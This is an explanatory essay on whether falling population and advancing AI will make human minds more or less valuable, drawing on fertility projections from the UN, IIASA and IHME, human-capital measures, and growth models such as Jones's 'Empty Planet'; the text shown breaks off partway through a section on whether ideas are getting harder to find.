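# Population decline, artificial intelligence and the value of unused human talent

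## The claim, the counter-claim and what each assumes

The world's population grew from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to 8.3 billion in 2026, but demographers expect it to stop growing and then shrink. Meanwhile, companies are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do more and more of the work that used to require educated people. Human minds may become more valuable because there will be fewer of them, or less valuable because machines will do the same work at a lower price. Which of these happens affects how much a society should spend on finding and training people whose ability now goes to waste.

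Population decline starts with births, which demographers measure by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if today's birth rates at each age held throughout her life. Replacement level, the rate at which each generation just replaces itself, is about 2.1 in rich countries and higher where more children die young. *As populations fall, nations that can tap human potential will succeed* (Bakhtizin, 2026) puts the world rate at about five in the mid-twentieth century and about 2.2 today. A population whose fertility drops below replacement keeps growing for a while, because large earlier generations are still having children and living longer than their parents did.

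### The case for scarcity

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the clearest recent statement of the optimistic answer. In *Marc Andreessen*, a Lenny's Newsletter podcast interview of January 29, 2026, he said that the workers who remain as the world's population shrinks will be "at a premium, not at a discount".

Andreessen attached conditions to his claim in the transcript *Marc Andreessen* (2026). He expects populations in many countries to shrink over the next ten to thirty years, and the United States and Europe to admit fewer immigrants, so employers there will have fewer people to hire. He thinks AI will do the jobs for which there are no people, so the economy need not contract. He estimates that mass unemployment would require productivity growth of 10 to 50 percent a year, far beyond anything on record.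 Even if the present rate tripled, jobs would come and go only as fast as they did between 1870 and 1930.

The condition about immigration narrows the claim more than it may seem to. Keeping a Nigerian engineer out of California makes engineers scarcer there but doesn't change the number of engineers in the world. Andreessen's forecast of a premium is therefore partly about pay in rich countries that keep immigrants out.

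The idea behind it is much older than current AI. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), the economist Julian Simon argued, against widespread fears that growing populations would exhaust the earth, that human ingenuity is the resource that makes all the others plentiful. Simon judged scarcity by price. In a 1994 essay, reprinted by Bradley (2014) in *More People, Greater Wealth, More Resources, Healthier Environment*, he observed that copper cost about a tenth as much, relative to wages, as it had two hundred years before, while the price of a barber's or a cook's time had risen in both India and America. Simon concluded that people were the one important resource growing scarcer, even as their numbers rose.

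That evidence does not fully support Andreessen's claim. Wages rose during the fastest population growth in history, so a shortage of workers cannot have been the cause. They rose because better technology made each hour of work more productive, and Simon attributed the better technology to there being more people to think of it. *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, a chapter of the book's 1996 edition, traces this reasoning back to William Petty, who wrote in 1682 that one is more likely to find an "ingenious curious man" among four million people than among four hundred. If Petty and Simon were right, a shrinking population would slow the technological progress that raised wages. Simon's thesis is therefore a rather weak reason to expect higher wages as the population shrinks, though it is a strong reason to regret the minds lost when fewer people are born.

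Simon also had to explain why China and India, despite having the most people, had not led the world in invention. He attributed this partly to poverty, which limits schooling, and partly to institutions, arguing that a large population produces few ideas where rulers or customs keep people from acting on them. He quoted the historian Shepard Clough on the Indian caste system and on medieval Europe's limits on choice of occupation. The theory therefore allowed from the start for unused talent, meaning ability that people have, or could have developed, but do not use in the work where it would matter most.

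In *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (2023), Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, turned Simon's worry into a forecast. He assumes that people with new ideas drive technology, and that technology drives living standards. In a simple economy, more people are enough to produce more ideas. As knowledge accumulates, only those who have learned a good deal of it can add to it, so the number of educated people begins to matter more than the total population. Education and rising incomes also lead parents to have fewer children and invest more in each. Eventually schooling yields less too, because a researcher must study longer to reach the edge of what is known, masters a narrower piece of it and has to work in larger, more cumbersome teams. By then the population is ageing and may be shrinking, and progress continues more slowly.

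Kenny believes the world is close to that point. The stock of schooling among American adults grew by 2.7 percent a year between 1950 and 1980, but by only 1.4 percent a year over the next three decades. Older populations start fewer companies and spend more of their money on services such as care, where productivity has always risen slowly. Kenny places most hope in giving women, children of poor families and people in poor countries a fairer chance to innovate. Kenny cites an estimate by the economist Charles Jones that having seven times as many researchers by the end of the century could add 0.4 percent a year to growth. Kenny expects a slowdown but sees "no reason to panic".

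Kenny's argument has weaknesses. It measures technology largely by patents and productivity statistics, which Kenny admits miss much of what technology does for people. Its judgement about AI has aged worst. In January 2023, Kenny found that machines were not helping research nearly enough to make up for the missing innovators, with "little sign of that changing soon". Three years later, Andreessen was describing AI systems that developed new theorems and, as some of the best programmers admitted, wrote better code than they could. This does not affect what Kenny wrote about the supply of people, but the conclusion that progress must slow no longer follows from it.

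### Which peak

Human capital is economists' term for the knowledge, skill and health that make people's work productive. It made up 64 percent of global wealth in 2018, compared with 6 percent for farmland, minerals and other natural capital, according to a World Bank estimate that Kenny quotes. Cognitive capacity, a related quantity, is the total thinking ability available to a society, or the number of people multiplied by how able and well trained they are. "Peak human intellectual potential" would be the time when the world's total human thinking ability, used and unused, is greatest. Neither economists nor demographers have an established term for this peak.

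It also conflates two events that are decades apart. One is the peak in annual births worldwide, which Kenny dates to 2012. Japan, which began to age early, gives an idea of what follows. Smith (2026) notes in *Humanity was hitting a wall before AI came* that the country had seven million fewer people in their twenties in 2023 than at that age group's peak.

The peak in trained ability is still to come. In 1950 only 28 million people of working age had any education beyond secondary school. By 2020 there were 840 million, and the number may pass a billion by 2030. Part of the delay is the time it takes to grow up. A study of 2,026 notable scientists and inventors, cited by Kenny, found that their contributions peaked at an average age of 39, which people born in 2012 will not reach until 2051. The rest comes from the spread of schooling, since college enrolment worldwide has climbed from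 10 to 40 percent in half a century. But growth is slowing. The number of working-age people with higher education doubled between 2000 and 2020 and may rise by only 58 percent in the following twenty years.

### Worth to whom

"Worth more" can refer to private or social value, and the argument often conflates the two. The private value of people's work is what they earn from it. Its social value is what it is worth to everyone, including those who benefit without paying.

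Private value depends largely on the marginal product of labour, the extra output gained by adding one more worker or one more hour of work. A farm with plenty of land and two labourers gains a lot from a third, and much less from a thirtieth. When workers become scarce relative to the land, machines and buildings they use, each worker's marginal product rises, and in a competitive market wages tend to rise too. Andreessen's premium comes from this mechanism.

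Unlike loaves of bread, ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. A better bread recipe can serve every baker who learns it. The total benefit grows with the number of users, and the inventor usually collects a small part of it.

The two values can move in opposite directions, as an example with invented figures shows. A plant breeder earns $100,000 a year and each year produces a new wheat that is worth one dollar to each of ten million households. If the number of breeders falls by three quarters, because the young generations shrink first, and the number of households falls by half, seed companies compete for the remaining breeders and the salary rises to $130,000. The same wheat takes as much work as before but is worth a dollar to each of only five million households, so the breeder earns more for work that is worth half as much to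 everyone else.

The opposing argument starts from the possibility that a computer program could breed equally good wheat for $20,000 a year. Both values would then drop. No company would pay the breeder's old salary, and if the breeder retired, society would lose no wheat and would only have to run the program instead.

### The case against

An employer who needs a contract checked or a program written wants the result, and has no reason to pay a person more than it would cost to get the same result from a machine. The machine's cost then limits what people can earn from intellectual work, however few people there are. On this view, human intellect could become both rare and poor value for money, as hand-copied books did after printing.

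The economist Anton Korinek makes the extreme case that if developers build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'*). Andreessen said AI is the philosopher's stone that the alchemists never found, because it turns sand, the most common thing in the world, into thought, the rarest. This image fits Korinek's case better than Andreessen's own, because gold would have become cheap if the alchemists had learned to make it from lead.

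Andreessen has two replies. He thinks AI multiplies skill more than it replaces it, and reports that very good programmers among his friends now find themselves ten times as good as they were. He also denies that the amount of work is fixed, an argument that David George, a partner at his firm, set out at length in May 2026. George argued that when a technology makes one activity cheaper, people find new things to want, and somebody has to provide them. He wrote that after the spreadsheet arrived, America lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about a million and a half financial analysts. Lichtenberg points out that the firm has billions of dollars in AI companies and would suffer if the public came to see AI as a destroyer of jobs. That is a reason to check the argument, not to dismiss it. The argument's real limit is that the spreadsheet took over some tasks and left people better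 at others, but could not do the analysts' work. Its history therefore cannot settle what happens when a machine can do the new tasks too.

In *It's Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) finds it absurd that the same newspapers warn of running out of workers and of running out of jobs. He argues that these are opposite problems, so if one camp is right the other must be wrong. (Baker doubts that AI will take all the jobs, and cites studies that project a smaller effect on productivity than that of the technology boom of 1995 to 2005.) His argument is surely correct for one kind of work at one moment. But a country can be short of nurses while its young programmers look for jobs. AI systems also change from one year to the next, while populations change over decades, so a surplus of mental labour could come first and a shortage later, or the surplus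 could last.

### Four premises

The claim that scarcity will make human minds more valuable, and unused talent worth developing, rests on four premises:

1. Total cognitive capacity will fall.
2. Demand for thinking will not fall with it.
3. No cheaper substitute will appear.
4. Unused talent can be found and developed at a reasonable cost.

Whether capacity falls depends partly on how much average ability and training rise. If the population drops by 20 percent, they must rise by 25 percent to keep total capacity level. It also depends on whose ideas contribute to progress. Kenny finds that across 49 countries, having more adults with higher education is associated with more patents, but having a larger adult population is not once higher education is taken into account. Simon thought that much progress comes from people with little schooling, such as a taxi dispatcher who works out a better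 way to deploy ten cars. Few dispatchers file patents, so Kenny's figures cannot refute this view. If Simon is right, expanding higher education will compensate for population decline less than Kenny's figures suggest.

Demand is harder to estimate, because a smaller population has fewer customers as well as fewer thinkers. Half as many pupils need about half as many teachers, but research does not scale down in the same way, since a vaccine for four billion people takes as much work to discover as one for eight billion. The need for researchers can therefore persist while the sales that would pay for them shrink, in which case their social value would stay well above what their salaries reflected.

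For Andreessen's forecast to hold, AI must be good enough to substitute for the people who are missing, or the economy will contract as he fears, but not so good and cheap that it competes for the work of those who remain. He expects regulation, professional cartels and slow institutions to keep it between these two points. Those obstacles might delay change for a long time, but they do not limit what the machines will be able to do.

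The premise about unused talent is hard to reconcile with the one about falling capacity. Bakhtizin argues that population size alone is not enough, and that countries which use their present large working-age generations to train engineers and scientists will gain a lasting advantage. If unused talent proves plentiful and cheap to develop, trained ability could keep growing long after births have fallen, and any premium for scarce talent would be small or slow to appear. Spending on training would still be worthwhile if the trainees' discoveries were worth more than the training cost, whatever happened to their pay.

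## Projections of population and of trained ability

Demographers forecast a population from a count of people by age and sex. To move one year ahead, they make every group a year older, subtract the deaths expected at that age, and add or subtract migrants. They then calculate births by multiplying the number of women at each childbearing age by the birth rate for that age, and add the babies as the youngest group. Repeating these steps about 75 times extends the forecast to 2100. Migration cancels out for the world as a whole, and death rates usually change slowly, so forecasters disagree mostly about births.

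A change in births takes decades to affect the number of adults, since everyone who will be 25 in 2050 is already alive. Low fertility also stops population growth only slowly. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* attributes 79 percent of the growth expected by 2054, around 1.4 billion people, to the momentum of today's large young generations. The number of women aged 15 to 49 will keep rising until the late 2050s.

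After that, small differences in fertility compound. If replacement level is 2.1, a fertility rate of 1.8 makes each generation 86 percent as large as the one before, and a rate of 1.5 makes it 71 percent as large. After three generations, or about ninety years, 100 births become 63 in the first case and 36 in the second. Samir KC, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, extended four scenarios to 2300. According to IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), the largest projected population is 1.6 times the smallest in 2100. By 2300, the projections range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion.

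### Four dates for the peak

The United Nations' 2024 population projections are the usual reference, and no 2026 revision has replaced them. In their medium scenario, the world's population grows from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN's demographers put the chance of a peak within this century at 80 percent, up from around 30 percent in 2013.

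IIASA works with the Wittgenstein Centre, a Viennese group that forecasts education levels as well as population size. In their central scenario, SSP2, world population peaks at 10.13 billion in 2080 and falls to 9.88 billion in 2100. *Birth dearth or baby boom*, by the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., compares this scenario with a lower forecast from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, in which population peaks at 9.73 billion in 2064 and falls to 8.79 billion in 2100. IHME's range for 2100 is 6.8 to 11.8 billion, which includes the SSP2 figure. A later University of Washington estimate, reported by The Week (2024), moved the peak to about 9.5 billion in 2061.

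In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University forecast the earliest population peak, at about 9 billion people around 2056. They expect the decline to go "first slowly, then fast" (quoted in Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). Their forecast is close to the UN's low-fertility scenario, which peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053.

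| Forecast | Peak | What happens to low fertility |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, medium scenario | 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | Rises to an average of 1.4 by 2100 in countries already past their peak |
| IIASA, central scenario | 10.1 billion, about 2080 | All countries converge on 1.75 in the very long run |
| IHME, reference scenario | 9.7 billion, 2064 | No general return to replacement level |
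| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 9 billion, about 2056 | A small recovery and little more |

The UN bases its projected rebound in fertility on 39 countries where fertility fell below two and then rose for at least two consecutive five-year periods. *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse Than You Think* (Pielke, 2025) describes a talk in which Fernández-Villaverde objected that the assumption "does not make a lot of sense", with South Korea as one of his examples. Some past rebounds occurred because women had postponed children, which lowers the yearly rate until the postponed births arrive. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick accept that kind of recovery. *New Paper* (Sawyer, 2026) reproduces their conclusion, in which they guess that fertility will stay near 1 child per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and near 1.5 in northern Europe, and add that AI could change all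 of this.

IIASA assumes higher fertility than the UN does. South Korea's rate is now about 0.8 children per woman and would have to more than double to reach IIASA's figure of 1.75. IHME instead ties fertility to women's schooling and access to contraception. It expects both to spread, so it forecasts that fertility will be below replacement level in 183 of 195 countries in 2100.

However, the rebound cannot explain most of the gap. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is still a third smaller than the last, so the recovery the UN projects would slow population decline in countries like Italy without ending it. More depends on how far fertility falls in countries where it is still moderate. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) provides a fairly independent check on the UN's projections, since its forecasts come from a neural network fitted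 to past fertility. Of 43 populations with moderately low fertility in 2023, the network forecasts that fourteen will fall below 1.5 by 2038, compared with seven in the UN's projections. For 44 populations already below 1.5, it forecasts a modest average rise, but none goes back above 1.5, compared with nine in the UN's projections. This evidence suggests that the UN is somewhat too optimistic about both groups, though some rebound in the populations with the lowest fertility is plausible.

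Recent birth counts also support the lower forecasts. Aris reports that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. Fertility in 2025 was about 0.87 births per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.52 in Brazil, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, a news summary of the economists' paper. However, the shortfall is little more than 1 percent of the world's births, and countries that publish new figures quickly may not be typical.

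Nobody knows today's world fertility rate precisely. *Human Extinction* (2025) lists current estimates of 2.2, 2.25 and 2.29, and notes that civil registers in 194 countries capture only about 77 percent of births. The highest estimate is from the US Census Bureau, which projects 10.9 billion people in 2100. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the 2026 rate at no more than 2.19, compared with the UN's 2.23. Their figure is just below 2.2, their estimate of the worldwide replacement rate, but they concede that the margin of error is larger than the difference. In an earlier interview with the journalist Derek Thompson, Fernández-Villaverde said that world fertility had fallen below replacement in 2023 (Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*).

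The UN's population projection for 2100 is about 700 million lower than it was a decade ago, while IIASA raised its own by more than a billion in a recent update. The Wittgenstein Center (2024) kept its long-term assumptions, which rest on expert judgement, and updated only the recent data and the trend drawn from them. World population will therefore probably peak between the mid-2050s and the mid-2080s, and the latest birth figures suggest the earlier half of that range. The evidence is weakest for sub-Saharan Africa, where fertility is highest and where Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that official figures overstate births in some countries.

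The choice of forecast matters much less for the supply of trained people before 2050 than for total population. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) gives a range of 8.9 billion to more than 10 billion for world population in 2050. Most of that difference is people who would be under 25.

### From the peak in births to the peak in trained ability

Younger age groups generally peak in number before older ones. Births peaked around 2012. Children born then will be 18 to 21 between 2030 and 2033, so the number of people at the usual age for starting college should peak in the early 2030s, or slightly later if child survival keeps improving. IIASA expects the working-age population, aged 20 to 64, to peak in the second half of the century. The total population peaks later because retired people are living longer. The number of graduates peaks last, since it can grow as long as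 their share of adults rises faster than the number of adults falls.

These are world averages, and many countries are far ahead of them. According to the UN, the populations of 63 countries and areas, home to 28 percent of the world's people, peaked before 2024. CNA's *EU population to peak in 2029 before long-term decline* (2026) reports that the European Union will follow in 2029. In about a hundred other countries, the share of people of working age will keep rising until at least 2054.

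IIASA's Guillaume Marois and colleagues combined population size and education in one measure, the human capital-weighted population. It weights each person aged 20 to 64 by their level of education and the quality of their country's education system. The unit is a person with the world's average human capital in 2015, so a hundred workers who are each 20 percent more productive than that average count as 120. The researchers estimated the measure for 185 countries from 1970 to 2020 and projected it to 2100.

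In the central scenario, the weighted population keeps growing after the headcount starts to fall. Its growth slows in the last decades of the century, but it does not decline before 2100. Weighting the population also changes where the world's ability appears to be. In 1970, Europe and North America had 26 percent of the world's people and 60 percent of its human capital. By 2020, Asia had 60 percent of both. Africa should have a third of the world's human capital by 2100, but only if its schooling keeps improving and makes workers more productive.

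If this projection is right, the premise that total cognitive capacity will fall is false for the rest of this century. The projection can be challenged because it starts from IIASA's population figures, which are among the higher ones, and assumes that schooling keeps spreading.

### When rising skill no longer makes up for falling numbers

Total capacity grows at approximately the growth rate of headcount plus the growth rate of average skill. It peaks when average skill grows as fast as headcount shrinks.

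The UN expects the countries whose populations have already peaked to lose 14 percent of their people over thirty years, or about 0.5 percent a year. If average skill in such a country rises by 0.7 percent a year, its total capacity, meaning population multiplied by average skill, grows by about 0.2 percent a year. If both rates hold for fifty years, the population falls by 22 percent, average skill rises by 42 percent, and total capacity grows by 10 percent.

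If schooling levels off, skill growth drops by 0.2 percentage points each decade. Skill growth falls to 0.5 percent after ten years, when capacity peaks at 1 percent above its starting level. After twenty years, capacity has returned to that starting level. Skill stops growing after 35 years, and from then on capacity shrinks as fast as the population. After fifty years it is 12 percent smaller than at the start. Population is the same in both cases, so the difference in capacity comes entirely from whether each generation keeps learning more than the last.

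The assumed slowdown is realistic. In the World Bank's *The fading dividend of past human capital reforms*, Arthur Mendes and Steven Pennings estimate that better schooling and health now raise the average worker's productivity by almost 1 percent a year. Much of this gain comes from better-educated young workers replacing those who retire. Today's children typically have about four more years of schooling than their grandparents, after adjusting for how much they learn. If future children get no more schooling than today's, skill growth will slow by 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points per decade and approach zero around 2080, when today's children retire. A country whose workforce shrinks by 0.5 percent a year would then reach peak capacity around the 2050s.

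The Bank's economists also estimate that skill growth would slow about half as quickly if countries improved education and health at the typical historical pace, and need not slow at all if they matched the fastest quarter of past reforms. Galego Mendes and Pennings (2025), in *The Contribution of Human Capital to Current and Future Growth*, find that including higher education adds 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year but does not remove the slowdown.

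IIASA finds no peak in trained ability before 2100, largely because its central scenario includes further progress in schooling, whereas the World Bank's baseline includes none. With typical reform, skill would still be growing by roughly half a percent a year in 2080. In the UN's medium scenario, the world's population shrinks by less than 0.1 percent a year just after its peak, so trained ability would easily keep growing. If the population instead peaked in 2056 and then fell fast, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect, that growth could end well before 2100.

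After 2100, schooling is unlikely to offset population decline on any of these paths. IIASA's central scenario has the population falling by 58 percent between 2100 and 2300, to about 4.2 billion. To keep total capacity level, the average person would have to be 2.4 times as capable in 2300 as in 2100. In *Long-term population projections* (2024), Dean Spears and colleagues examined paths with and without a recovery in fertility. Pielke quotes them as finding that at a lasting fertility rate of 1.2, the population would eventually halve about every forty years. Average skill would have to double in the same time, and no school system has a record of doing that generation after generation.

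### Whether education can make up for an older population

Multiplying headcount by skill assumes that more of one can make up for less of the other. Economists and demographers disagree about this assumption in their debate over the demographic dividend, the extra growth a country can enjoy when falling births leave it with many workers and few dependants.

*Beyond headcount and human capital* (Shin, 2026) sets out both sides of a dispute over whether education alone explains the demographic dividend. The demographer Wolfgang Lutz and co-authors studied 165 countries and found "a clear dominance of improving education over age structure". They concluded that the dividend comes from human capital, so a country with few births can keep prospering if it educates its children well. Members of the same school of thought later argued that low fertility need not hold back China. Rainer Kotschy,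 Patricio Suarez Urtaza and Uwe Sunde replied that the dividend is "not a mere education dividend" and arises from age and education changing together. If they are right, an extra year of schooling may do less for an old workforce than it did for a young one, and IIASA's weighted figures overstate what ageing countries will be able to do.

Later evidence supports a position between the two. A study of Chinese cities over two decades, in which Lutz took part, found that the mix of skills had come to contribute more to growth than the supply of working-age people, though the two still worked together. Shin finds that age structure alone reveals little about a population's capability. Among countries with similar shares of working-age people, a measure of capability based on the World Bank's Human Capital Index Plus is up to 4.78 times as high at the ninetieth percentile as at the tenth. Shin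 acknowledges that comparing countries at one moment cannot establish how growth responds as a population ages. Education can probably offset a good part of the decline in numbers, but it would be optimistic to expect it to offset the whole decline.

### What could lower average ability

Most projections count people's years of schooling, and some also adjust for how much they learn in those years. Recent test results suggest that this learning cannot be assumed to hold steady. In PISA, the international test of fifteen-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the average mathematics score in member countries fell by almost 15 points between 2018 and 2022, and the reading score by about 10. By the OECD's rule of thumb, 15 points is roughly three quarters of a year of school. School closures during the pandemic explain part of the fall, but how much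 is uncertain because scores in several countries were already falling. If the loss lasts, these pupils will have weaker skills throughout their working lives, which will run until the 2070s.

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, conducted in 2022 and 2023, found that average literacy had risen significantly over the previous decade in only two countries, Finland and Denmark, although more people had degrees than before. Numeracy held up somewhat better. The comparison over time is less certain than the scores, because the OECD changed how it administered the test and included more people who spoke the local language poorly. Even so, the results suggest that growth in the number of graduates can overstate growth in ability.

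IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn. The rise has since reversed in some rich countries. This reversal is well documented in a few of them, but a worldwide one is unproven. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied Norwegian conscripts and found that scores climbed for men born up to the mid-1970s and then declined. The decline also appeared between brothers, which rules out less able parents having more children as the cause and points to schooling, media or some other change in surroundings. It is much less clear that thinking ability has declined. An American study by Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues (2023) found falling scores for verbal reasoning and number series but rising ones for mentally rotating shapes.

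An older workforce might lower average skill even if no generation is less able than the last. Earlier comparisons of young and old people suggested that skills decline from about the age of thirty, but they did not separate the effect of ageing from that of earlier generations' poorer schooling. Eric Hanushek and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by testing the same German adults twice. On average, literacy and numeracy rose into the forties and then declined, slightly in literacy and more in numeracy. People who used these skills more than average at work and at home showed no decline. The two tests were only a few years apart and in one country, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. The results still suggest that how much skill people lose as they age depends partly on the work they are given.

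Schooling in poorer countries matters more to the world total than any of these, because most future workers will grow up there. Counterview's *World Bank* (2026) describes a World Bank report, *Building Human Capital Where It Matters*, which finds that progress has stalled or reversed across much of the developing world. Deficits in nutrition, learning and employment can cost people there 51 percent of their future earnings. The direction of this trend is fairly well established, but its speed is not, because many poor countries rarely test pupils. Fertility is falling fastest among poorer and less educated women, so a smaller share of children may grow up in homes where schooling is hardest to get, which would partly offset the damage. IIASA's forecast that Africa will hold a third of the world's human capital by 2100 still depends on educating many children who have not yet started school.

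## Economic models of scarcity: what fewer people do to the worth of each mind

Employers can partly replace educated workers with less educated ones, so economists explain the pay gap between the two groups by the number of workers in each and how readily employers switch between them. The elasticity of substitution, written ε here, measures that readiness. If it is high, a firm that cannot find a trained accountant hires a few clerks instead, and a shortage of accountants barely raises accountants' pay.

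The skill premium is the ratio of skilled to unskilled pay. While technology stays the same, it follows this formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

change in ln(skilled wage ÷ unskilled wage) = −(1/ε) × change in ln(skilled workers ÷ unskilled workers)

Small changes in a logarithm are close to percentage changes, so in this formula a 1 percent fall in the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers raises the premium by about 1/ε percent. The formula assumes that employers pay each group its marginal product.

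Suppose that ε is 1.5 and a country has 4 million graduates and 6 million other workers. If both groups shrink by 10 percent, there are still two graduates for every three other workers, so the premium does not change. The country has fewer accountants, but also fewer firms that need them. If only the graduates shrink by 10 percent, the logarithm of the ratio of graduates to other workers falls by 0.105 and the premium rises by about 7 percent. Graduates who earned 1.6 times as much as other workers now earn about 1.72 times as much.

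Even this overstates what the graduates gain. In the example, they receive about half of all wages. Given that share, the production function behind the formula implies that their pay rises by roughly 3.5 percent while everyone else's falls by about as much, because other workers have fewer skilled colleagues to make them productive.

A general fall in population therefore does not make talent more expensive. Ageing may even make it cheaper for a while, because the workers now retiring had much less schooling than the young people replacing them. If the same country's workforce shrinks by 10 percent while the number of graduates grows by 5 percent, it has 4.2 million graduates and 4.8 million other workers, and the graduate wage premium falls by about 17 percent.

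Demand can change too. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, fitted this kind of model to American pay from 1914 to 2017. The number of college-educated workers relative to others grew by about 2.6 percent a year, yet their pay premium ended slightly higher than it began, because new technology raised demand for them just as fast. After 1979 the growth of relative supply slowed from 3.1 to 2.1 percent a year, and Autor and colleagues attribute 62 percent of the premium's faster rise after that date to this slowdown. This is probably the best support in the wage data for the scarcity argument, since it shows that the premium can rise while the number of graduates is still growing. But the same study found that growth in demand for graduates slowed in the early 1990s, and that most of the recent growth in inequality has been among graduates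 themselves, so a model with only two kinds of worker explains little about the pay of the most able.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The American data imply an ε of about 1.62, within the usual range of 1 to 2.5. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, in *The Elasticity of Substitution between Skilled and Unskilled Labor*, collected 729 estimates from 76 studies and concluded in an early draft that the true American figure was 0.6 to 0.9. Their published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024), corrected for researchers' tendency to report some results more readily than others and reached a mean of 4 and a lower bound of 2. A 10 percent shortage of graduates would raise the premium by 12 to 19 percent on the draft's figures, but by less than 3 percent if ε is 4. The team's estimate changed so much between versions that any single value is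 weak evidence on its own. The published estimate suggests, however, that the 7 percent in the example is too high.

The formula also works badly as a long-range forecast. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, add a term for technology that makes skilled workers more productive at everything they do. For this term to explain the rise in the American premium between 1963 and 1987, skilled workers' productivity would have had to grow by 11.3 percent a year. That would have raised total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at least 1.9 percent a year, but its growth was 1.2 percent. They think the formula leaves out the effect of machines taking over particular tasks.

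### More machines and land for each worker

The premium compares one group of workers with another, so it could stay level while everyone's pay rose. If the workforce suddenly shrank by a tenth and the number of machines stayed the same, wages would rise by about 3.6 percent in a standard model where a third of income goes to the owners of capital.

Jones (2022) explains in *The End of Economic Growth?* why this cannot go on. Populations shrink by 1 percent a year or less, while machines and buildings wear out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more. As the workforce shrinks, firms stop replacing equipment that nobody is left to use, and capital per worker settles at a constant level. Hiroaki Sasaki and Keisuke Hoshida found that population decline could raise income per person forever, but they assumed that capital never wears out.

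Some of the gain remains, however. If capital wears out at 5 percent a year and people save a fixed share of their income, the same standard model implies that moving from a stable population to one shrinking by 1 percent a year eventually raises income per worker by about 12 percent. That equals roughly six years of growth at 2 percent. Countries with many retired people may save less, and would then gain less.

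Land does not wear out, so land per person can keep rising as the population falls. Jones asks whether a lone Robinson Crusoe with the whole earth to farm would be extremely rich. Crusoe presumably would not be, since one person can work only so many fields. Sasaki showed that when labour and other inputs are hard to substitute for each other, the growing abundance of the other inputs adds nothing to long-run growth.

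### A ceiling on knowledge

A smaller population does lasting damage, however, because it produces new ideas more slowly. Ideas are nonrival, so income per person depends on their total stock.

Jones reduces this to a very simple economy in which everybody works and sometimes has a useful idea. Let N be the number of people and A the stock of knowledge, measured so that income per person rises in proportion to it. He considers two equations for the growth of knowledge:

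Constant difficulty: growth rate of A = α × N

Rising difficulty: growth rate of A = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

The constant α measures how good people are at finding ideas. The exponent λ accounts for people making the same discoveries. At λ = 3/4, twice as many people make discoveries only 1.68 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 2, once knowledge has doubled, the same number of people produce a quarter of the previous percentage growth.

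With a stable population, the constant-difficulty equation gives steady growth forever. If difficulty rises instead, growth keeps slowing, although knowledge has no upper limit. Only a growing population can then hold the growth rate steady. Economists call models with rising difficulty semi-endogenous growth models. With Jones's parameters, population growth of 1 percent a year would give long-run income growth of a little over 0.3 percent a year.

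If the population instead shrinks by 1 percent a year, all the years that people will ever live from now on add up to only what a population of today's size would live in a century. Leaving duplication aside, humanity will then discover in its entire future only what today's population could have discovered in those 100 years. Knowledge approaches a ceiling as the population dwindles to zero, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet".

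Suppose income per person is growing at 1 percent a year when the decline begins. Under constant difficulty, it eventually reaches about 2.7 times today's level. Under rising difficulty, it reaches only about 1.6 times today's level if λ = 1 and β = 3, or 1.9 times if λ = 3/4 and β = 2. Slides by Jones (2021), also titled *The End of Economic Growth?*, show that with 2 percent initial growth, income reaches 7.4 times today's level under constant difficulty but still only 1.9 times under rising difficulty, because faster growth uses up the easier ideas sooner.

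All this would happen slowly. Jones writes that knowledge takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling under rising difficulty and around 250 years under constant difficulty. Those figures match his formula for a population shrinking by 0.5 percent a year. At 1 percent, the rate in his income examples, the formula gives 49 to 73 years under rising difficulty and about 97 years under constant difficulty.

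People at the ceiling would still be better off than people are today. They would become poorer only if society also lost knowledge, a possibility Jones mentions but does not model. He says the paper is not a forecast. Its central result is that a shrinking population is different in kind from a small one, because even a small population would keep getting richer if its size held steady.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

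The two equations give very different ceilings, so it matters which is closer to the truth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested them in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers. If the difficulty of finding new ideas were constant, this ratio would be constant too.

For the whole American economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides spending on research and other intellectual products by the pay of highly educated workers to calculate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If new ideas had stayed equally hard to find, productivity growth should also have risen 23-fold, but it fell somewhat. Growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year, halving roughly every fourteen years.

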